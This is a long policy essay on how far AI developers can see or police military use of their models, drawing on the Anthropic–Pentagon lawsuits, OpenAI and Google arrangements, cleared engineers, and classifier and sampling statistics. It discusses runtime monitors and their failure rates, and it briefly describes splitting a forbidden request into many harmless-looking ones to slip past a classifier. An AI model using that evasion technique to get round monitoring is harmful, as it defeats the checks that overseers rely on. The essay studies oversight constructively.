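The best evidence about a real deployment comes from Anthropic's lawsuits, because the Pentagon made the company's access to Claude a central issue. On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael wrote a four-page memo that, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contained the government's entire rationale for its actions. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines. In a 17 March declaration to the court, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

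Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a declaration three days later. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* quotes him as saying that Anthropic has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable a model during an operation. He also said that Anthropic can provide updates only if the government and the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, approve them, and that it has no access to the prompts or other data that military users enter.

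Anthropic went further in its main filing in the Washington case, the *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) of 22 April. It said it could not "operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" once the military was using Claude through a partner's platform. (A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity for signs of a particular behaviour.) Anthropic could influence how Claude behaved only before the Pentagon put it into operation.

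Judge Lin's order gives the most detailed public description of the monitoring. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Lin found that Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block a request or affect the model, and Anthropic, which set the red lines, cannot see the scores. There should still be a record of which prompts the monitor rated as most risky, and an auditor with a legal right to enter the system could start with that record.

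Anthropic could not follow the military's work through updates either. A deployed Claude model does not change, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real tasks, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. It responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, so it learns about military uses only what the Pentagon chooses to mention. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over its restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, from which it would learn very little about how they were using the model.

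The government changed its argument during the San Francisco case. In a second declaration, on 24 March, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and discussed only the risk in updates. Government lawyers later told the court that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". At the hearing on 30 July, according to Parloff's live notes (*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026), the Justice Department's James Harlow argued that Anthropic had "privileged access" to its models and that each update was an opportunity to slip in a new guardrail. Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, answered that every frontier developer has this kind of access before deployment. He added that the government had turned to updates only after Anthropic made clear that it had no control after deployment.

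The Washington court was more receptive to the argument about updates. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by noting that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a reasonable concern about future models, but training new versions does not let Anthropic see how the military uses the present one.

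Anthropic had a motive to tell the courts that it could not see or do anything, since the government was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. But the Pentagon had an equally strong motive to prove the company wrong, and the access to do so. It audited the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions, and did not claim in the San Francisco case to have found any. Lin treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. Ramasamy's account is therefore about as reliable as public evidence on a classified system is likely to be.

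This account may overlook the developer's own engineers. In the Washington case, another declaration by Michael, on how Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, referred to "cleared Anthropic engineers". Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give such engineers access to a deployed model, and that they would work at its direction and under its oversight. The reply was a good answer to a charge of sabotage, but it gives little reason to hope that the same engineers would check on the Pentagon.

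Anthropic's two red lines were therefore promises by its customers, which the company had no technical means to enforce or monitor. In February it said that, to the best of its knowledge, its exceptions had not affected any government mission. It could only have based that statement on what customers and partners told it.

A developer in this position can still ask how the military is using its model, but the Pentagon has treated asking as a reason for distrust. The government's case against Anthropic included a question that an executive reportedly asked a contractor about a military operation. At the July hearing, according to Parloff, Harlow argued that no company executive should question how and why the military was using its technology. The government took this position even though Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object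 to that use of Claude.

Michael also complained about a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Anthropic would have learned of some uses in advance through such calls, but the Pentagon would have had no reason to call about a use it considered permissible, even if Anthropic disagreed. Most disputes over the meaning of "mass surveillance" would probably be of that kind.

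### What OpenAI has and has not disclosed

OpenAI describes an arrangement that should let it see more. It keeps its models in the cloud and says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack and will update the classifiers itself. It also says it will not supply models without safety training or install any models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those on a drone. Safety researchers with security clearances will help improve the systems over time.

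A cloud-only restriction does not guarantee that the developer can see how its model is used. Claude also ran in a cloud, and Anthropic could not read any of the prompts. The restriction does rule out the deployments that would be hardest to monitor, such as a model on a drone with no network connection. But the announcement does not identify who operates the cloud. If a third party does, OpenAI could have as little access to the usage record as Anthropic had, unless its contract provides for more.

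The statement about classifiers is more important, because Anthropic told the courts that it couldn't operate or access any. A classifier has to receive a request to label it. If OpenAI's description is accurate, its software is a real advance on Claude Gov's monitor, because it processes the military's requests and probably the answers too, and OpenAI can change what the software looks for.

OpenAI has not disclosed what happens after a classifier flags a request. The system might store the flag where no OpenAI employee can open it, as with Claude Gov's risk scores, and OpenAI would then know no more than Anthropic did. The government might instead release only totals, so that OpenAI learns, for example, that there were 14 surveillance flags in June but not what any of them concerned. OpenAI would then know when to ask questions. Or a cleared employee might read the flagged requests at a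 secure site, in which case OpenAI could fairly claim to be checking its red lines.

OpenAI also has not disclosed how long anyone keeps the logs. Boaz Barak argues that monitors need not catch every query, because mass surveillance takes many. That argument depends on somebody keeping the queries long enough to compare them. Suppose a unit makes 200 ordinary-looking searches a day and gradually builds files on the members of a political group. A reviewer with three months of logs has a fair chance of noticing, but if the system deletes everything after a week, there may be no pattern left to find.

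It is also unclear who reviews the flags. OpenAI's promise that safety researchers will be "in the loop" could mean that they read flagged requests every morning, or that they advise on new classifiers without ever seeing a real flagged request. The second arrangement would weaken both the oversight and the classifiers. People who build a classifier need to know which requests it wrongly flagged and which it missed, and OpenAI's staff can't learn that from invented examples alone.

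It is also unclear whether the Pentagon must approve changes to the classifiers. Requiring approval would let the customer inspect and delay changes to the system that monitors it. Otherwise, OpenAI can change what gets blocked on a classified network without its customer's consent. That is very close to what Harlow said the Pentagon feared from Anthropic, and the words "full discretion" suggest that OpenAI does have this power. The Pentagon may simply trust OpenAI more than Anthropic. Lin concluded that, of the factors the government still relied on, only trust was unique to Anthropic. Or the safety stack may have less power over military users than the announcement implies.

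Amodei took the second view. In a memo to Anthropic's staff on 27 February, which Lin describes from a report by The Information, he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a rival within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to it, so his opinion deserves less weight. Still, the phrase would be fair if it turned out that nobody outside the Pentagon could read the classifiers' flags.

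Full access to the requests and answers would not be enough for OpenAI to verify that its red lines were being followed. One of those red lines covers high-stakes automated decisions. A personnel office might ask a model to score 300 service members as security risks and return a ranked list. If an official then studies each file before suspending anyone, the model has given advice, but if the official signs the list unread, the model has in effect made the decision. The usage record could be identical in both cases, because the difference is in what the official did with the answer.

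OpenAI could therefore catch some breaches from its logs, particularly when a user states an unlawful purpose or an agent carries out the forbidden step itself. It could not confirm from those logs that no breach had occurred, though it claims in its announcement that it can verify this.

### Google's adjustable filters

Google reportedly gives the Pentagon access to its models on classified networks through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Government programmers and contractors can use an API to build their own tools on the model. This arrangement resembles an integrator's platform, with the government or its contractor as the integrator. The tool's operator would know who the user was and which files went into the request, but Google would receive that information only if the tool sent it or the contract required it to be shared. It is unclear from the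 reported terms whether Google's staff can read any of the requests.

Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks, in a deal that gives the company no veto over lawful operations. A filter is a classifier that can block content. There are good reasons to adjust one for a government customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A military chemist who studies nerve agents would have similar trouble with filters designed for the public.

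Loosening a filter can also reduce the evidence available to reviewers. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and blocks and logs anything above 60. If Google raises the threshold to 90 because the government asks it to, a request that scores 75 will go through unlogged, and a reviewer who looks only at the filter's log won't see it. Google could avoid this by blocking less but still logging everything above 60, but the reported term covers what the government may ask for and includes no such safeguard. On paper, OpenAI is in a stronger position because it has "full discretion" over its own stack.

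Google might learn something from the requests for adjustment. If the Pentagon asked it to relax a filter that stops users from tracking named individuals, Google would learn that somebody wanted to do this and that the filter was stopping them, but not who the individuals were or whether a court had approved the tracking. A dated list of adjustments, with the reason given for each, would still be worth keeping for an outside auditor who could ask those questions later.

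### Layers that no known arrangement gives the developer

None of the three suppliers is known to learn where the data came from, what the legal authorisation was or what people did with the answer, except partly, through details that a user mentions or steps that the model takes itself. No supplier is known to learn the user's unit either, though one that operates its own service would normally see an account number. OpenAI appears to see the most, but the public evidence shows only that its software processes requests, and its staff may not be able to read them.

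The Pentagon could supply more of this information by requiring every request to carry a tag with the user's unit, the dataset and the number of the order that authorised the work. An integrator's platform may already hold much of this, so adding the tags might not be especially hard. A classifier could then flag any search of purchased location data that lacked an order number, and a reviewer could count how many such searches each unit ran.

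Tags would catch carelessness more reliably than deceit. The analyst who traces phones as a favour to the sheriff could enter the number of a genuine order from the drone investigation, and the request would look authorised. A checker would have to read the order to see that it covered a different warehouse. But the order may be secret, and a cleared engineer without a need-to-know could not read it.

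## What embedded engineers do and what their clearance allows

An embedded engineer's need-to-know comes from their assigned task, so what they may read depends on the job the developer and the military have agreed on. As far as public documents show, that job is to make the model useful to the customer.

### The job

The fullest public description of the work is OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov*. The engineer works with defence, intelligence and other federal customers, finds out what they need, and builds it. If a planning staff wanted a weekly summary of ship movements, for example, the engineer would configure the model, write the standing instructions that accompany each request, connect the model to a database of reports, and then work out the causes of any errors, such as confusing two ports with similar names. The engineer also manages relationships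 with the customer's leaders and tells OpenAI's research and product teams what would improve the models.

An "embedded" engineer may not sit beside the same analysts all year, because the post covers several government deployments at once and involves up to 50% travel. The duties include delivering "observable systems", meaning software that records enough of its own activity for engineers to diagnose faults. Those records could also help someone looking for misuse. But the listed duties do not include checking whether a use is lawful, and the ideal candidate can "spot risks early, adjust without slowing down", whereas a person checking for unlawful use would sometimes have to slow things down.

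Developers also train military users. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, gave OpenAI a one-year agreement worth up to $3.5 million. The public record on HigherGov, a contracts site, describes the work only as "AI platform training". Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, notes that this was more than the $2 million the Pentagon had so far committed under OpenAI's better-known "frontier AI" contract. Agreements of this type don't appear on the government's main spending website, which helps explain why hardly anyone noticed. Trainers hear what users hope to do with a model, often before the users know how to do it. The record doesn't show whether embedded engineers gave this training.

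OpenAI promises to have "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop" as well as engineers. Alignment researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend. OpenAI calls its staff's involvement "additional assurance" on top of the contract and the safety stack. A researcher who studies how models fail has less reason than an engineer to want a particular project to succeed, and may find it easier to object. But a researcher in San Francisco would depend on what engineers reported and classifiers flagged.

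The public documents don't make clear how many of these researchers there are, whom they report to, or whether they can look into a particular military use. OpenAI has advertised a related job, leading national security cyber evaluations, for someone with a clearance who would arrange tests with government partners and pass the findings to the safety teams. Those tests examine what a model can do, so OpenAI would not learn from them how an intelligence unit had used it.

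### What the Pentagon contracts add

In 2026 a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit led to the release of more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four developers agreed in July 2025 to give the Pentagon briefings, training and forecasts of their own products' risks. Their engineers and policy experts would also join "tabletop exercises", in which participants work through an imagined crisis.

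In return, the developers could receive data for testing their models and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". Their staff may therefore learn a good deal about what the military wants to do. But the briefings' stated purpose is to inform the development and use of the technology, so an engineer who used one to question an operation would be going beyond that purpose.

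OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, contains the clause on embedded engineers. These engineers help government employees set up and use the system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which are the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. An engineer could therefore work very close to the staff who plan strikes.

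The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The section might give OpenAI's staff the right to read flagged requests, or it might describe how the Pentagon supervises OpenAI. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but that is weak evidence about their classified work, because The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent agreements.

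Another document in the set suggests that the Pentagon may want engineers to make models refuse less often. It lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI said that the document was a Pentagon draft and that the company had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon later said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The February amendment has the same heading about testing and refinement, but the government redacted the text beneath it.

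Even if OpenAI never agreed to the phrase, customers will see refusals as faults. When a model refuses to rank bridges for an airstrike, the planner is likely to call the engineer. While the frustrated customer waits, the engineer has to decide whether the safeguard misfired or worked as intended.

No public document gives embedded engineers a duty to check legality, or a right to the records they would need to do so. OpenAI says its deployment architecture and classifiers let it "independently verify" its red lines, and it describes the engineers as "helping the government". The redacted section could give them a stronger role. If it does, OpenAI has good reason to ask the Pentagon to release that part.

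### How an engineer gets access

The company needs a clearance before any of its employees can use one. The main rules are in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The responsible agency must decide that the company's access would meet a legitimate government need and be consistent with national security. A government agency or another contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company.

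The company then asks the government to clear an employee. For Pentagon contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and normally decides whether to grant the clearance. Companies may request clearances only for people whose work requires access, and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. A developer that wanted several cleared lawyers on call to discuss its red lines would first need classified work that required them.

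The contract further limits an engineer's access. A classified contract comes with a Pentagon form, the DD 254, that specifies the level of classified information the contractor needs and where staff may handle it. Within those limits, whoever holds a document must still decide whether the engineer's task requires it.

Some classified information requires more than a clearance. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. Special access programmes, some of which the government doesn't publicly acknowledge, protect particularly sensitive operations or technology. OpenAI's advertisement for engineers asks for a "TS/SCI" clearance, meaning Top Secret with eligibility for SCI. The government sponsor must still approve the holder for each compartment or programme, and the holder attends a briefing, known as an indoctrination, before seeing anything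 in it. An engineer could therefore maintain a model for months without learning that a special access programme was using a copy of it.

OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, another job advertisement, describes the person who runs this system inside the company. The manager handles access, briefings, inspections and incident reports in a role that the government customer designates, and has the authority to "stop or escalate activity that would violate security requirements". The manager can therefore halt work if someone leaves a secure room open, but OpenAI has published no equivalent authority for an employee who thinks the military is using a model unlawfully.

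The reporting duties that come with a clearance also concern the protection of secrets. When the Pentagon turned the manual into a regulation, it said in the Federal Register (2020) that the aim was to prevent "unauthorized disclosure". The regulation requires all cleared contractor staff to report certain events to their security officers, such as foreign travel and some contacts with foreigners. These duties help the government learn of possible leaks from the engineer, but they do not help the developer learn of possible misuse.

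The government can suspend or revoke a clearance, and a contractor's employee can contest a revocation. A military customer rarely needs either step to end an engineer's access to a programme, because it can decide that the engineer's task no longer requires that access. The engineer then attends a debriefing and keeps the clearance, but can no longer see the programme's information. A commander annoyed by an engineer's questions about a strike could use this process without mentioning them.

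### What the engineer cannot tell the company

Anyone who signs Standard Form 312, the usual secrecy agreement, promises not to pass on classified information without first checking that the recipient may have it or getting written permission from the government. The agreement covers conversations as well as documents, and it applies even when classified information isn't marked. The promise normally lasts for life. An engineer who breaks it can lose their clearance and job and, in serious cases, go to prison.

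Suppose an engineer is repairing the program that traced phones in Laredo and notices that the analyst's order covers a different warehouse. The engineer can't email a manager about it, because even a vague message about a surveillance problem at a Texas base might disclose something classified. The engineer also can't ask the company's general counsel whether the search breaches the contract, unless that lawyer has the right clearance and a need-to-know and the two can meet in an approved room. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of the law, but an engineer who suspects them of doing so has to challenge the classification through official procedures. Protected channels for reporting wrongdoing lead to government bodies, so using them would not inform the company's leaders.

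Some of those leaders will have clearances. Under the eCFR, a contractor's appointed security officials, including a senior manager, need clearance to the same level as the company. The company can formally exclude other executives and directors from classified information if the government agrees. Even a cleared chief executive has no general right to hear what every engineer has learned, because the need-to-know rule still applies. The board might have to decide, without hearing what the military had done, whether to give up a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

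On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, by The Intercept's count. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike, and he did not know. Perhaps nobody at Anthropic knew, since the company could not read military prompts. But even if one of the "cleared Anthropic engineers" mentioned in Emil Michael's declaration had known, Amodei might well have had to give the same answer.

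### Google's Classified Team in Israel

Google planned a similar separation between cleared staff and the rest of the company for Project Nimbus. Under this $1.2 billion deal, signed in 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including the military. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) draws on two internal Google reports, one written before the company won the contract and one after.

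Both reports describe a "Classified Team" within Google, made up of Israeli nationals with security clearances. The team would receive information from Israel "that cannot be shared with" Google, train with government security agencies, and join drills built around specific threats. Google's cloud division had no comparable arrangement with any other country, according to the first report. The drills suggest that the team was meant to protect the service from attack. The published extracts don't describe it as responsible for checking how Israeli agencies used the service.

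Despite this closeness, Google expected only "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use its software. The company could not restrict which services or information the government moved to the cloud, and according to the first report, this rule specifically covered the defence ministry and the Israeli Security Agency. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to assess the human rights risks, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google made its full set of cloud AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

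Google might also have been unable to act on anything it discovered. The company maintains that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. But according to an Israeli government overview of the contract, reported by The Intercept (2024), only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply to the cloud services. An investigation carried by The Wire found that the deal prohibits Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even when it breaches their own terms. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the companies also can't shut down their services in Israel or deny them to a particular government body.

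Google did not answer The Intercept's detailed questions about what it could see. It repeated an earlier statement that it had been "very clear" about the contract and the policies that govern it, and that "nothing has changed". It has long described Nimbus as not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. The internal reports are partly consistent with this. According to them, Nimbus covers unclassified work from the defence ministry and the security agency, while another contract, Natrolite, covers the classified work. Google did not answer a question about its part in Natrolite. EFF complained in 2026 that Google had repeatedly promised to answer EFF's questions about Nimbus, but that more than a year and a half had passed without meaningful action.

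These reports record what Google expected in about 2021, so they can't show how the Classified Team worked in practice. Nimbus is also a general cloud contract, and an engineer who builds tools for analysts would probably learn more about their work than a team that guards data centres. Still, Google was ready to employ people who would know things about its customer that the company could never know. Their clearances would let Israel share secrets with them but would not let Google supervise Israel.

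Google may also be unable to see how the US military uses its models. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, that Google "has no visibility" into how the Pentagon uses its models on classified networks. Krell was commenting as an outsider, and Google has not published the terms that would confirm or refute his claim.

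### Access that a checker would need in writing

An embedded engineer could do real checking if the contract provided for it. The written terms would need to include at least these:

- Checking for unlawful use as an assigned task, in both the contract and the DD 254. Without it, the engineer has no need-to-know for most of the evidence.
- The usage records of every unit the checker covers, including requests that no classifier flagged. The checker, and not the unit, should choose which ones to examine.
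- The papers behind a request, such as the order, the purchase contract for the data, the lawyer's approval and, for a strike, the target file.
- Admission to any special access programme that uses the model, or at least a count of the programmes that remain closed to the checker.
- Permission to question users and the military lawyers who advised them.
- A company lawyer and a senior executive with access to the same programmes, and an approved room where the three can talk.
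- An agreed form of unclassified report to the board, giving for example the number of cases examined and the number in which the military withheld records.
- Written reasons, sent to an official outside the unit, whenever the military ends the checker's access.

The Pentagon would have legitimate reasons to resist some of this. Each additional person who knows about a secret operation might leak it, and few commanders would want a supplier's employee reading target files to decide whether the supplier approves. The last two items would be easier to concede because they give the developer almost no operational detail. If the developer's board learned that the military had withheld records in 40 of 50 cases, it would know that it could not rely much on its checker's assurances.

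### What presence adds

Even without these rights, an engineer in the building learns things that aren't in any log. In the Laredo case, the analyst might tell the engineer over lunch that a friend in the sheriff's office had asked for a favour. The usage record would show only an ordinary search with a genuine order number.

Engineers also hear about projects early. A unit that wants to connect a model to purchased phone location data may well ask an engineer to build the connection weeks before anyone runs a search. The engineer can then ask whether a lawyer has approved it, while the plan is still easy to change. An auditor who arrives a year later can only establish what went wrong.

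Their technical skill also helps. If someone writes a tool that splits one forbidden request into 40 harmless-looking ones to get past the classifier, an engineer who knows the system could recognise the trick from the code, while a lawyer reading the 40 requests might see nothing unusual.

But there will be few engineers and many users. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* questioned how "technical experts in the loop" could oversee an organisation with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. The engineers wouldn't have to watch everyone, because far fewer people choose targets or search Americans' data. The greater difficulty is that engineers go where customers want help. A unit that wanted to hide something could build its own tool, or have an integrator build it, without asking OpenAI for help.

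Engineers may also be unsure what their employer forbids. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, the former OpenAI researcher Sarah Shoker describes the leading developers' military policies as vague and changeable, and thinks they should be clearer, even to the developers' own employees. One of Shoker's examples is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's openly available models. OpenAI said the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. But depending on how one reads that policy, a tool that turns a commander's speech into instructions for drones could count as part of a weapon or as separate office software. An engineer on such a project could therefore be unsure whether to object, even knowing exactly what the tool did.

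The engineer also works for the company that supplies the tool. OpenAI's advertisement offers between $145,800 and $280,000 a year plus equity, so the engineer has a stake in the company's success, and a large part of the job is keeping the customer happy. The engineer may also have built the tool that needs checking. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* raises a similar concern about industry leaders' growing role in testing and overseeing technologies "they have a financial stake in".

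The employer's attitude to the customer also matters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in March that Pete Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept. Engineers will also have noticed that the government held it against Anthropic when a question was raised about the Maduro raid. A group of employees resigned from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind in 2026 over sales to the military. Wolman (2026) reported for the Israeli news site ynet that they considered the oversight of military use inadequate, and that staff feared speaking up would damage their careers.

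The resignations also show that employees of these companies can act against their own interests. An engineer who saw a soldier use a model to track a former partner would very probably report it. But divided loyalty does more harm when the facts are unclear. An engineer who is facing a deadline and half suspects that an order covers the wrong warehouse can easily assume that a lawyer has already checked.

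## Finding unlawful use in usage records

An engineer who gets access to the usage records still has to find the few requests worth investigating. A large command could easily send a model a million requests in a few months. Reading them at one a minute would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

The checker can instead run a classifier over every request, read a random sample, or use software to look for patterns across requests. Anything found this way is only a lead, because legality often depends on orders, contracts and approvals that aren't in the log. Nobody has published an estimate of how often military users ask a model for something unlawful, so any worked example has to use an invented rate.

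### Classifiers and false alarms

Suppose 10 out of 1,000,000 requests are unlawful, and a classifier catches 95% of the unlawful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. It would flag 9 or 10 unlawful requests and about 10,000 lawful ones, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be correct. A team that can retrieve the documents for 50 flags a day would need about 200 working days to review them all. After a few hundred false alarms in a row, the reviewers may well stop reading carefully.

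The share of flags that are real is called precision. If p is the share of requests that are unlawful, t the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of lawful requests that it flags by mistake, then:

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When unlawful use is very rare, the share of lawful records wrongly flagged matters far more than the share of unlawful records caught. If 10 in a million records are unlawful, raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would find half a case more on average, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% would remove about 9,500 false alarms.

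Published tests can hide this problem because they usually contain a far higher proportion of bad cases than a real log would. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of software that reads AI agents' records for signs of outside interference. In the tests that mixed good and bad cases, between 16% and 86% were bad. Given one bad session and one clean one, Abbasi and colleagues' own detector would rank the bad one as more suspicious 88% of the time. Yet they calculated that if only 2% of sessions were bad, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. At 10 bad cases in a million, the same formula gives about 25,000 false alarms for every true one.

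Much lower error rates are possible in some fields. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that needs little computing power checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. On real traffic the system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. At the lower rate, a million requests would produce 500 flags, which the same team could clear in two weeks.

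Other research accepts far more errors. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares monitors that look for hacking, and it chose the rival monitors' settings by how much they caught when allowed to flag 5% of harmless material. At that rate, a million lawful requests would produce 50,000 false alarms, though this may be a sensible way to compare monitors.

Anthropic's low rate would be hard to match when looking for unlawful military use. A request for help making a nerve agent is plainly alarming, so its text tells a classifier a lot. But the request to trace phones in Laredo reads the same whether it is lawful or not. A classifier could still flag the types of request whose paperwork a reviewer should see, such as searches of purchased location data or rankings of named people. That might cut the number of requests to review from a million to a few thousand.

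The nearest precedent for building such a classifier with a security agency is one that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about power or medicine, and wrote the list at a classification level that let it share them with Anthropic's team. Because Anthropic had to protect its users' data, the two sides tested the classifier on invented prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

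That is a good result from a small test. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. Zero errors on 300 harmless prompts would still be compatible with a true error rate of almost 1%, and only some of these prompts were harmless. On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic found that a second tool, which summarises many flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

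Pentagon lawyers could probably write a similar unclassified list of signs that someone is using a model to watch Americans. The Middle East episode suggests that cleared staff would still have to correct the classifier's mistakes on the real network.

A detector that works in one setting can also fail in another. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one public collection of agent records and tested them on another, where they did no better than chance. The detectors' ranking also reversed once fewer than about half of the tool calls involved tools that had appeared in training. A general language model given written instructions for spotting suspicious actions did much better, although it had not been trained on either collection. Even so, most of the alarms from one version of it would have been false at a 2% attack rate. Classified networks probably have many tools that appear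 in no public collection, so a detector's score on civilian data is weak evidence of how it would perform in military use until someone repeats the test on military records.

OpenAI must also decide whose definition of mass surveillance the classifier should apply. A classifier trained on the everyday meaning will flag analysis of purchased data that the Pentagon considers lawful, while one trained on the Pentagon's meaning will let that analysis through. Astral Codex Ten doubted that OpenAI could enforce its red lines unless its safeguards were allowed to block some lawful uses. Flagging a request for later review is less contentious than blocking it, because the user still gets an answer.

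### Random samples

A classifier checks only for violations its builders expected. A random sample of records can reveal violations nobody expected, and it also lets the checker estimate how common violations are. The checker has to draw the sample, because a unit that chooses its own records could leave out those that show violations.

The size of the sample depends on how rare the violations are and how easily a reviewer can recognise one. Let p again be the share of requests that are unlawful, and let r be the chance that a reviewer recognises an unlawful request on reading it. A randomly chosen record then has a probability of pr of producing a finding, and n records have a probability of (1 − pr)ⁿ of producing none. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the number of records needed for a 95% chance of at least one finding:

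n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pr)

The table gives rounded results for some illustrative values.

| Share of requests that are unlawful | Records needed if reviewers recognise every violation (r = 1) | Records needed if reviewers recognise one in five (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,500,000 |

The formula assumes that the log is much longer than the sample. For a log of a million requests with 10 violations, a sample of about 259,000 records would be enough if r is 1, but that is still far too many to read.

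Sampling therefore works well for common faults, such as analysts routinely searching without entering an order number. To find rare ones, the checker can sample from a narrower set of searches. If all 10 violations are among 20,000 searches of data about Americans, 1 in 2,000 of those searches is a violation, and a sample of about 6,000 would probably include at least one.

Reviewers' access to information matters as much as sample size. If the fact that determines whether a use is lawful is in the order and the reviewer sees only the request, r is close to zero, and no sample is large enough to make up for that. A few thousand requests with their supporting documents could be more useful for finding unlawful use than the whole log without them.

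It is also easy to claim too much from a clean sample. If reviewers find no violations in 3,000 random records, and would have recognised any that were there, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 requests are unlawful. A log of a million requests could therefore still contain almost 1,000 violations, or almost 5,000 if the reviewers would have recognised only one in five.

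Samples can also test a classifier. If reviewers read 3,000 requests that the classifier passed and find several it should have flagged, the checker can use those examples to improve the classifier.

### Searching for patterns

Some misuse shows up only when somebody compares many requests. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to make such comparisons. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title and a short description. Analysts can then browse the groups without reading the conversations. On almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true categories with 94% accuracy. The automated steps cost about $49 for a run over 100,000 conversations.

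In one case, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff looked into the accounts, decided that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. A military reviewer might use the same method to notice that a unit was compiling files on the members of a political group through daily searches that each looked unremarkable.

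Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find errors in Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers had flagged requests for help with a CV, possibly because CVs contain many personal details, which also appear in attempts to track someone. A military personnel office could trigger the same false positives every day.

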